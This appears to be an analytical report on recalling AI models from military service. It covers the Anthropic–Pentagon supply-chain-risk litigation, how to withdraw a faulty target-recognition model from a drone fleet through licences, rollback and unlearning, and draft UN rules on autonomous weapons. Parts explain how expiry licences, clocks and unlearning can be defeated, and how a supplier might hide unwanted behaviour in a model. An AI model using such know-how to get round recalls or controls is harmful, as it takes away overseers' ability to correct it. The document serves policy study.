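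By August the government had largely dropped the argument about a back door and conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train unwanted behaviour into a model before delivering it. At an appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had also set aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time" and asked about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that his colleague Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

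This worry is harder to dismiss, because testers can miss rare behaviour. If a model wrongly refuses a share r of requests, and testers try n typical requests, the chance that they see no refusal is

(1 − r)^n

If a model refuses one request in 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 tests will all miss the problem. With 50,000 tests the chance falls below 1%, but only if the test requests resemble the ones that soldiers will make in a war. The same calculation applies to the models that replaced Claude. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that Anthropic was different because there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". That prospect is a reason to distrust the company's future terms, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would hide restrictions in a model, since it had argued openly for the existing ones.

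The court's findings also mean that Anthropic could not have carried out a recall itself. A supplier without a remote switch can't disable a model during a battle, but it also can't withdraw a faulty one. If Anthropic's engineers had discovered in April that Claude Gov misread certain maps, they could have warned the Pentagon and trained a corrected model, but every installed copy would have kept misreading maps until the Pentagon or a contractor replaced it.

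### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief why it had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The laws define the risk differently, so the results are less contradictory than they look.

| | Section 3252, on sensitive military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
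|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage the system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage the product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September |

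Lin ruled on the day Hegseth's original six months ran out. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in Section 3252, that the government had denied the company a hearing before acting, and that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her evidence included an email of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, in which Michael told Amodei "we are very close here" about a new contract. That email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

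Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the appeal, accepts that judges may review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. This argument is more careful than the one in Michael's memo because it doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile.

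The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, said the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. He noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. One case, in 2025, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Katsas also relied on the dispute about the operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

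Anthropic answered that it had no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A frozen model would have kept working after a dispute, but it would have fallen behind other countries' models within months. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that a product can be a risk even if its supplier has no bad motive, because the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

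Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that Congress had in mind deliberate subversion by deceptive means. The law does not, in her view, cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Henderson thought Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the opposite of what she argued.)

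In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, which favours the majority. But if "manipulate" covers every design choice that makes a product refuse a task, the other words in the list add little, which favours Henderson. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to coerce suppliers.

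The two courts disagree more directly about free speech. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit held that the government had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The record has support for both explanations. Anthropic's refusal came first in the Pentagon's reasoning, but Hegseth also accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which are unusual accusations in a procurement decision.

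The majority's reading would make future recalls easier, because an official who wanted contractors to remove a dangerously unreliable model would not have to prove that its maker meant harm. In urgent cases, the Act also lets the government act first and hear from the supplier afterwards, although Anthropic denies that this case was urgent. Under Henderson's reading, the government would need some other authority, such as a contract clause, to force contractors to remove an honest company's faulty model. A clause might be better anyway, because it could name the faults that justify a recall, and the supplier would know them before signing.

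### The appeal and the next supplier

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. The government's appeal against Lin's March ruling is on hold until the Washington case is settled.

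A victory for Anthropic would matter more to contractors than to the Pentagon. It could let them use Claude in military work again, but no court has suggested that the Pentagon must take Claude back. A recall's practical effects can therefore outlast its legal grounds. By the time a judge rules, the users have moved to other models, and moving them back would require new tests, approvals and prompts.

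Michael's main lesson from the affair was "to get multiple models", and the Pentagon has since brought in several suppliers. Breaking Defense also refers to a Trump memo intended to prevent a repeat of the dispute. A second approved model should shorten the next removal considerably, because most of the testing will already be done. It helps less if programmers have built an application around how one model behaves, or if several applications fall back on the same substitute. The Pentagon could check for these problems by switching off one supplier's model for a day in an exercise and seeing which programs stop.

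The "any lawful use" clause removes one cause of conflict with suppliers, but it doesn't address bankruptcy, a security breach or a model that turns out to be unsafe. The clause may also make a safety recall harder to start, because a supplier that has seen what happened to Anthropic might hesitate to tell the Pentagon that its model isn't fit for a particular use.

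## Recalling a learned model from a drone fleet

The Pentagon replaced Claude mainly on servers and networks that it or its contractors ran. In a drone fleet, every aircraft carries its own copy of the model, and some aircraft will be out of contact when the recall order comes.

Suppose an army has 10,000 reusable attack drones, each running version 7 of a target-recognition model on board. An operator normally chooses the target, but if jamming cuts the radio link, the model can find a vehicle and guide the attack by itself. In December, investigators discover that version 7 mistakes some civilian buses for troop carriers in low winter sun, and the defence ministry orders a recall. The army has to list every copy of the model, reach each drone, disable the model or restore an older version, test a replacement, and prove that version 7 is gone.

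An error in one company's model could affect tens of thousands of weapons. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 Hornets, one-way attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September 2026, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). Most of the strikes relied on AI guidance developed by the drone's American manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy. Another American company, Auterion, has a $100 million contract to put its guidance software on 50,000 Ukrainian Shrike drones, according to the French article *La société américaine Auterion va équiper 50 000 drones Shrike ukrainiens*.

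### Listing every copy

Besides the aircraft on the army's register, copies of version 7 may be in spare guidance modules, on the laptops technicians use to load software, in simulators, on the contractor's servers and in backups. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine's small drones as modular, with interchangeable equipment. If a mechanic moves a guidance module from a crashed drone of this kind to a sound one, the model moves with it and the register is no longer accurate.

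Headquarters may not know which units have bought the model. *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, reports that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones that use AI, and that the government's online marketplace for military technology offers 46 AI products. If units can order guidance modules themselves, only their records will show which of them have version 7.

Technicians can find exact copies with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so a scan will find version 7 even if somebody has renamed it. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the scan will miss a copy that the contractor compressed to fit a cheaper chip, even though that copy probably makes the same mistake about buses.

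### Models that descend from the faulty one

Engineers often make new models out of old ones. In fine-tuning, they train the finished weights a little further, say to recognise boats. Jang, Lee and colleagues point out in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) that people routinely download a model, fine-tune it on their own data and pass it on. In distillation, engineers train a second model to imitate the first one's answers. If version 7 labels a picture of a bus "troop carrier", the second model learns to do the same, even though the two share no weights.

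The army therefore needs a record of which weights each model started from, which models it learned to imitate, and which data it trained on. The data may matter most, because competing companies can train on the same data. Ukraine's defence ministry offers companies a shared collection of five million labelled battlefield frames, and more than 100 companies have access to a separate platform with data on aerial targets. If version 7 misidentifies buses because somebody mislabelled a batch of shared pictures, a competitor's model could make the same error even if it wasn't derived from version 7. A recall order that named only version 7 would leave the competitor's model in service.

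Drones that go on learning in use are the hardest to list, because each one ends up with its own model. The draft international rules on autonomous weapons would limit such learning. Testers could examine a random sample of the drones. If a share s of the drones has a fault, the chance that a sample of k drones contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 1% of a fleet of 10,000 drones is faulty, testing a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty drone. But the army would still not know which of the other 9,700 have the same fault, so it would have to test them all or replace the model on every drone.

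Other software may depend on version 7. The tracking program, for example, might lock on to a vehicle only when the model reports at least 80% confidence. If the next version reports 70% for the same clear picture of a tank, the tracker will ignore the tank. The list has to include programs like this because someone must adjust them before the army can change the model.

### Reaching each drone

The recall requires fairly little technical work. If a technician with a cable needs 15 minutes per drone, 10,000 drones take 2,500 hours, which 50 technicians working eight hours a day can finish in just over six days. Bringing the technicians and the drones together will probably take longer, since some drones are at the front, some are in crates and some may be on loan to an ally.

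The army can't count on a radio order reaching a drone in flight, because AI guidance works without a radio link. Such guidance began spreading on Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025, according to Trench Art, a website that covers the war. The defence ministry wants every drone at the front to have it.

Russia has tested drones that have no link to an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes Russian Molniya drones that attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and had no antenna to receive an operator's signals, so nobody could have recalled them after launch. One of them killed three civilians at a petrol station on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed it to fly to the station and that it then picked its final target itself by recognising objects such as propane tanks.

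But whoever loaded the route had that drone within reach shortly before takeoff. An army can program the laptop that loads routes to reject any drone with version 7. This suits one-way drones such as the Hornet, because a launch team handles every one of them and there are far fewer teams than drones. The teams' laptops must still receive the recall order, and at Ukraine's rate of about 110 Hornets a day, each week of delay means another 770 launches.

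### What an expiring licence costs

An expiring licence can stop drones that the recall order does not reach. The licence is a small file with the drone's identity, an expiry date and a digital signature that only the licensing office can produce. The drone's computer checks all three before take-off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a licence with the same contents for AI chips, and says that someone can renew it without an internet connection by bringing the new licence on a physical drive. Couriers could bring new licences to drones at the front in the same way.

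The army can choose how much a lapsed licence disables. If the lapse turns off only target recognition, an operator can still fly the drone by hand. Checking the licence only on the ground avoids the risk that an expiry disables functions mid-flight.

The cost is that sound drones lose their licences too. Assume that a drone's chances to renew come at random, on average every m days, and that the licence lasts L days. Divide those L days into n short intervals. The chance of no contact in any of them is (1 − L/(nm))^n, and as the intervals get shorter this approaches

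e^(−L/m)

With a contact every three days on average, the results for the fleet are:

| Length of licence | Licences that lapse before the next contact, out of 10,000 renewals | New lapses across the fleet | Longest a drone can keep working after a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | About 970 | About 320 a day | 7 days |
| 14 days | About 94 | About 31 a day | 14 days |
| 30 days | Fewer than one | About one a week | 30 days |

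Each lapse lasts until the drone's next contact, which takes another three days on average. With a 7-day licence, roughly a tenth of the fleet is therefore out of action at any moment. A 30-day licence avoids nearly all of this, but a drone that renewed just before the recall and then lost contact could go on mistaking buses for troop carriers for a month. If the army can tolerate k drones out of action in a fleet of N, the shortest licence it can use is

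L = m × ln(N/k)

or about 21 days for ten drones out of 10,000.

The licensing office can also send each drone an order, at its next contact, to disable version 7 at once. By the same formula, about 970 drones will not have received the order after a week, 94 after two weeks and fewer than one after 30 days. So if contacts are random, a 14-day licence stops only the last 94 drones, and a 30-day licence adds almost nothing. The licence is worth having mainly because some drones will never make contact again, such as those that are stolen or on loan to an ally who disagrees with the recall.

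### Jamming, false clocks and captured drones

Jamming breaks the assumption of random contacts, because it cuts off many drones at the same time. Imagine that the enemy separates a brigade with 2,000 drones from the licensing office for ten days. Under a 7-day licence, the formula predicts about 194 drones out of action at any moment. In fact all 2,000 are out of action by the seventh day. Under a 14-day licence, a drone drops out within the ten days if its last renewal was at least four days old when the jamming began, so the brigade loses

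2,000 × e^(−4/3) ≈ 530 drones

and under a 30-day licence it loses two or three.

An enemy who learns how long the licence lasts knows how long to jam before attacking. The army could give the brigade's commander a reserve licence to keep in a safe, but a commander who opposed the recall could then use it to keep version 7 in service. Sending renewals by courier is slower but leaves the decision with the licensing office. An army that expects heavy jamming is probably better off with a 30-day licence and a slower recall than with a fleet that the enemy can ground in a week.

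An expiry date also requires a clock that nobody can tamper with. Many devices get the time from navigation satellites, but Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that electronic warfare in Ukraine often degrades or fakes those signals. A fake signal with a date in 2030 could make the licence of every drone in range look expired. An operator who wanted to keep using version 7 could feed the drone last month's date. Engineers can make both tricks harder by having the drone's computer store the latest date it has accepted, reject anything earlier and ignore sudden jumps forward.

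A licence can also expire based on use instead of time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests AI chip licences that run out after a set amount of calculation. For a drone, the equivalent might be 20 flights. This needs no clock, but a drone kept in a depot for a year could still make all 20 flights with the faulty model.

A recall order cannot reach a drone that the enemy has captured. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its terrain images and read code that showed its intended targets. Some of the other drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that investigators had already linked the same Nvidia module to three other types of Russian weapon. An enemy who recovered version 7 could discover its fault with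 buses and park old buses as decoys.

Encryption makes this harder if the key stays inside the drone's chip. But the computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says it is unclear whether current AI chips could withstand a physical attack to extract such a key.

### Licences in hardware

The strength of a licence depends on where the check is.

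| Where the check is | What someone must do to remove it | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Edit the program | Any programmer can write it today |
| Firmware, the built-in code that starts a chip | Break the chip's protection against unapproved code | May be possible on current AI chips through an update |
| The chip's own circuits | Defeat the circuits physically | Needs new chips |

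*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) called enforcement in the chip's circuits "largely theoretical". It describes a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. The nearest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for customers who pay for them. For a drone, running the chip at 1% is nearly the same as turning it off. A model that normally examines 30 frames a second would examine one every 3.3 seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than 90 metres.

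*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks in each chip. Each block needs regular permission and stops its part of the chip if the permission runs out, so a thief would have to defeat many of them. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the roughly 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. However, designing and making a new chip takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Drone fleets might switch to the new chips faster than data centres, because armies lose so many drones.

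American legislation is moving towards location checks instead. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) would accept on-site audits, written certifications or location checks by signal. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out requiring any mechanism that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The bill was still a proposal in May 2026, when Dorsey argued for it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026). To check location by signal, a trusted server times how long a chip takes to respond. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s, but the method can't work on a drone with no antenna, because the drone can't respond to the server.

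The Zaporizhzhia drone is a good argument for stronger controls. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone's Nvidia computer is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers. If the chip had needed a licence, the issuer could have refused to renew it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the Chip Security Act could lead to mandatory kill switches and new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. It also matters who issues the licences. If Nvidia or the US government did, it would have power over every army that uses the chip, and Ukraine has already experienced the risks of that kind of dependence in the Starshield dispute.

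### Going back to version 6

While the army is recalling the model from the fleet, the ministry can forbid autonomous attacks when the sun is low. The ban requires no change to the software, but it relies on commanders to obey.

A rollback, which reinstalls an earlier version, is often the quickest technical remedy because the army has already tested version 6. But the army presumably replaced version 6 for a reason, such as poor recognition of the enemy's newest vehicles. The authorisation for version 6 may also have expired.

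Many devices are designed to reject older software, since attackers know its weaknesses. The chip keeps a version number that can only go up. To replace version 7 with earlier weights, the contractor therefore has to release those weights as version 8. The same protection then stops a technician from reinstalling version 7.

A careful update system also keeps two copies of the software on each drone, so the drone can start from the old copy if the new one fails to install. Version 7 may therefore still be on the drone after a successful rollback, and a drone that has trouble starting could load it again. Technicians need to overwrite the second copy as soon as they know the restored version works.

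If version 6 is no longer good enough, the army can turn off target recognition and fly the drones by hand until it has a replacement. That protects the buses, but where jamming is heavy, the drones need target recognition to reach their targets.

### Whether a model can forget

The contractor could also try to repair version 7. Training a new model from scratch can be slow and expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which alters a trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The contractor might remove the effect of the mislabelled pictures, or the whole category "troop carrier". In most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026, though, much of what had supposedly been removed was fairly easy to restore.

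In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested ten unlearning methods on image classifiers. An image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into an answer. After each method had made a model forget one category, the researchers tried to restore the category without real pictures. They generated random features, picked those that the last layer classified with the least certainty, labelled them as the forgotten category, and retrained only that layer. As a control, they did the same with models that had never been trained on the category.

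These are some of their average results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories:

| Method | Accuracy on the forgotten category after unlearning | After the attempt to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Control: retrained without the category | 0% | 33% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33% |
| SalUn | 8% | 81% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95% |
| Bad Teacher | 1% | 96% |

The control model, which had never seen the category, also reached 33%, so some of the recovery does not depend on old knowledge. After SCRUB, recovery was no higher than that on average, but DELETE and Bad Teacher left almost everything recoverable. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) had presented DELETE as the state of the art only the year before. Restoring the category modestly reduced accuracy on the other nine categories, from 95% to 91% in the case of DELETE.

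Jang and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods by identifying the features that the original model used for one category, such as birds or petrol pumps, and pushing those features back towards their original values while the unlearned model was running. With eight of the methods, the model again recognised more than 80% of the forgotten pictures in both image collections. Recognition stayed at 0% throughout only with a method that resets whole layers of the model. This is weaker evidence of a practical danger, because the test uses values from the original model, and anyone who has the original doesn't need to repair the altered copy.

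Even retraining a model without a category may not stop other programs from using its features to recognise that category. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained a simple new classifier on the features of models that had been trained without certain categories. In one setting it recognised 75.5% of the pictures in those categories, compared with 4.6% when the features came from a network with random weights. A good model's features evidently separate many kinds of object, including some that were not in its training data. If another program on the drones uses version 7's features, it might therefore still recognise troop carriers after the contractor has removed them from the model's answers.

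Cai and colleagues propose a remedy that disguises the features of a forgotten category as those of a remaining one, which brings recovery close to zero. But the remedy leaves the weights unchanged and depends on the owner to keep them private. An enemy who captures a drone might get the weights and could then bypass the disguise.

The results for language models are similar. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested methods for making a model with six billion weights forget a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. The harshest of their six main methods cut the model's accuracy on this material from 78.9% to 58.2%. With every method, one brief round of retraining on the same material brought accuracy back to between 75% and 79%. A recall would need forgetting that is permanent and leaves the rest of the model unharmed, and they found only one apparent case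 of this.

Stronger unlearning methods tend to do more damage to the model's other abilities. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), the method with the highest score for forgetting (93%) scored 87% for resistance to recovery, but it halved the model's score on a general reasoning test. The forgetting also may not last, because later training on harmless data can bring forgotten material back, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026). A drone that kept learning after such a repair could relearn the old mistake on ordinary flights.

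Whether suppressing knowledge is enough depends on why the knowledge has to be removed. The army's own technicians have no reason to restore an error about buses, so suppressing it may be good enough if the weights stay frozen and the model passes its tests. But if a treaty requires the army to remove a model's ability to recognise people, the army might want that ability back, and other governments could place little trust in unlearning.

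### Testing the replacement

Whatever the contractor delivers, testers have to show that the fault is gone. If they try n pictures of buses in low sun and the model makes no mistake, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such pictures is below about

3/n

Getting below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pictures, and an army may not have that many. The Ukrainian ministry's description of its five million frames mentions tanks, artillery, infantry and drones, but no civilian vehicles.

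The testers also have to look for new faults. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning a model for one setting can make it worse in others, including places that its training covered. Engineers who correct version 7 with winter pictures from one part of the front could make it perform worse in summer. The testers should therefore repeat all the old tests, with the tracking program attached. The US directive on autonomous weapons is of little help here because it does not say how often to re-evaluate a retrained model, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out.

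A safer model may find fewer targets. The Ukrainian ministry reports that its Avengers system detects 70% of the enemy equipment visible in video streams. If a replacement never flagged a bus as a target but found only half the enemy's vehicles, commanders would object, so the ministry should decide in advance how large a drop in detection it will accept.

The army can then install the new model on 100 drones first. If a new fault appears in one flight in 100 and each drone flies once a day, the chance of seeing it is 63% on the first day and over 99.9% within a week. During that week, operators have to fly the other 9,900 drones by hand or with version 6.

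### Proving that version 7 is gone

An inspector can be fairly sure that a single device no longer holds version 7 if she fills its entire memory with random data and reads the same data back, since this leaves no room for the model. Doing this to the whole fleet would be slow, but a drone with a suitable chip can instead send a signed report with the hash of the software it is running. The report is good evidence as long as nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. But even 10,000 correct reports would not rule out a copy stored outside the fleet, such as on a contractor's memory stick.

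The army could make this easier from the start by distributing the model only in encrypted form and recording who holds the keys. After a recall it would delete the keys, and any encrypted files it had missed would be useless. Accounting for a few hundred keys is much easier than searching for every file. But the contractor's engineers need a decrypted copy for training, and one of them may have saved it somewhere.

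Unlearning makes the proof even harder, because the altered model remains in service. Dehghani and colleagues describe it as an open problem to verify that the data no longer influences a model. A government that wanted to convince others would do better to replace the whole model than to promise that it had removed the data's influence from the old one.

There is also good reason to keep one copy. If a drone has hit a bus, investigators and courts need version 7 to find out why. The ministry could leave an encrypted copy with a court and split the key between the court and the accident investigator, so that neither could use the model alone. Everyone else would have to certify that they had deleted their copies, much as the Pentagon's contractors had to report on their use of Claude. The ministry would need penalties for false statements.

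### When software reaches the end of its life

Version 7 had to be withdrawn because of a fault, but it is less clear when an army should retire software that still runs. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) began a two-year project on this question in March 2026, led by the engineer Zena Assad. *Decommissioning military AI systems* (UNIDIR, 2026) sets out three tasks: to determine what counts as end of life for software, to explore different forms of decommissioning, and to understand repurposing as one of those forms. UNIDIR hopes to contribute to international technical standards.

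UNIDIR defines a system's end of life as the point at which it is no longer fit for purpose, and warns that using it any longer creates safety and legal risks. Engineers can check an aircraft for cracks in the metal, but version 7 has not changed since the contractor delivered it. It is unfit for flights in December because the light is different. By UNIDIR's definition it has reached the end of its life for winter flights, but perhaps not for summer ones.

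A ministry could tie a model's end of life to observable events. One would be failing the test that the model had to pass to be authorised. Another would be losing the data or staff needed to correct the model, since the next fault would then be permanent.

Repurposing a recalled model can make the recall easier to reverse. The army might use version 7 to count trucks at its own depots, where misidentifying a bus does no harm. This would save money, but it would also keep working copies and trained staff close to the drones, so a brigade short of good software could reload version 7 in an afternoon. A recall order should therefore specify whether it ends every use of the model or only its use in weapons.

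## Draft international rules on autonomous weapons

An army that recalls a faulty AI model depends on features built into its drones beforehand, such as an off switch or an expiry date. A treaty could require every state to include them. Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, and in September 2026 they agreed on the elements of a possible agreement. In November they put off deciding whether any such agreement should be binding.

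### The expert group and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose mines protocol sets failure rates for self-destruct mechanisms. In December 2016 its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a binding protocol or voluntary promises, so governments that wanted different kinds could still work on the same text.

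Consensus means that no member objects. The convention has 128 members, and if each had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it is

0.99^128 ≈ 0.28

The figure is only an illustration, because governments coordinate their positions, but a single reluctant member has great power over the wording. The advantage is that Russia, China and the United States, which never joined the Mine Ban Convention, take part.

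The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft he revised as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over three years under its mandate, mostly after he introduced this text. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the versions from the last year of the talks: rolling texts from December 2025 and June 2026, two draft reports and the final report.

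### Limits on a single mission

The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains the clauses closest to an expiry date. It lists several measures that states "should" take to keep weapons under human judgement and control, including limits on the types of targets, duration, area and number of autonomous attacks. It gives no figures for these limits.

The limits on time and area need each other. A drone that flies at speed v for a time t can reach any point in an area of up to

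π × (v × t)²

A weapon travelling at 100 km/h could reach an area of about 870 square kilometres under a ten-minute limit and 31,400 under a one-hour limit, slightly more than the area of Belgium. A time limit alone therefore only loosely restricts where a weapon may attack. A separate measure in the text would confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

A cap on engagements limits the damage from a faulty weapon during one mission. Suppose the army from the first section arms its 400 drones and allows each of them three attacks per flight, and that one attack in 100 hits a civilian vehicle by mistake. If a drone uses all three attacks, it makes 0.03 mistakes per flight on average and can never make more than three. But if the whole fleet flies once a day for 30 days, the total is

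400 × 30 × 0.03 = 360 mistaken attacks

and every one of those flights kept to its limits.

The limits reset at each launch. They resemble the check-in rule that Persi Paoli and Afina proposed for rules of engagement. That rule would pause a mission without affecting the army's right to send the weapon out again. The rolling text does not require a sunset clause that would end this right.

### Learning during a mission

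States should also ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The text does not define mission parameters, but they presumably include target types, area and time limit. A drone that extended its own patrol by an hour because it found more tanks would violate this clause.

The case where the parameters stay the same but the weights change is less clear. Suppose a drone has orders to attack tanks, and what it learns in flight leads it to classify tractors as tanks too. On a narrow reading, nothing has changed because its orders still specify tanks. On a broader reading, the drone has added a new type of target. The explicit mention of machine learning favours the broader reading, but a government could defend the narrow one.

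A later clause covers part of the gap by asking states to review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Lawyers and testers can examine new weights before engineers install them on the ground, but if the weights change in flight, the drone may attack a tractor before anyone has seen them. Both clauses also depend on the word "significant", so, as under the American directive, many small updates can add up to a large change that no one reviews. The phrase "human intervention" could also cover an operator who presses "accept" forty times an hour.

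### What "and/or" permits

The clause on deactivation asks states to ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A state can therefore satisfy it with an off switch, a built-in mechanism or both:

| Weapon | Does it satisfy the clause? | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that its crew can switch off by radio, with no timer | Yes | Jamming blocks the order |
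| Drone with no antenna that destroys itself after an hour | Yes | Nobody can stop it during that hour |
| Drone with a radio switch and a timer | Yes | Both may fail |
| Drone with neither | No | It attacks until it runs out of targets, power or ammunition |

The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas. They would have satisfied this clause if they had carried a self-destruct timer, but the one that hit the petrol station could still have killed three people before the timer ran out.

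The difference between "and" and "or" can be large. Suppose that jamming blocks 30% of orders to deactivate and that the timer fails in 2% of drones. If the two failures are independent, a drone with both mechanisms escapes control in

30% × 2% = 0.6%

of cases. A state that chose the radio alone would accept 30% and still comply. The amended mines protocol is much stricter with scattered anti-personnel mines, since it requires both mechanisms and caps the share that may fail.

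There are good reasons for some flexibility. An underwater drone may be too deep to receive a radio signal, and a ship's crew does not want a self-destruct charge in the gun that protects them. But negotiators could have required both mechanisms wherever feasible and asked states to explain the exceptions. They also left "timely" undefined. A ten-minute delay might be acceptable for a drone circling over the sea but is far too long for one already diving at a bus.

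Deactivation under this clause is not a recall either. A crew may switch a deactivated drone back on, and when a drone destroys itself, the rest of the fleet keeps flying with the same model.

### What changed in 2026

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft of the group's report on 3 September 2026, and the group adopted the final report by consensus the next day. The most important change for recalls was the deletion of a paragraph that had been in the December version. Under it, states "shall" refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy these once they no longer needed them. This exception resembled the one for training in the Mine Ban Convention. The deleted paragraph was the only clause that required states to get rid of weapons they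 already had.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture from the September draft. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties, according to a transcript of the session (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer of such weapons and the risk that they end up in the wrong hands, as Stinger missiles did.

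The group also changed its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The final report describes a combination of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without a human operator intervening. Earlier versions had required the parts to be functionally integrated. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning was the same, but Aurel Sari, a legal scholar, disagrees in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is free may fire. Under the new wording, that temporary combination could count as a weapon system, and a different one could form a minute later.

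If Sari is right, a time limit could be hard to apply. When one launcher's timer runs out, the computer can pass the target to another launcher whose timer has just started. A recall would have to cover the shared software as well as the launchers.

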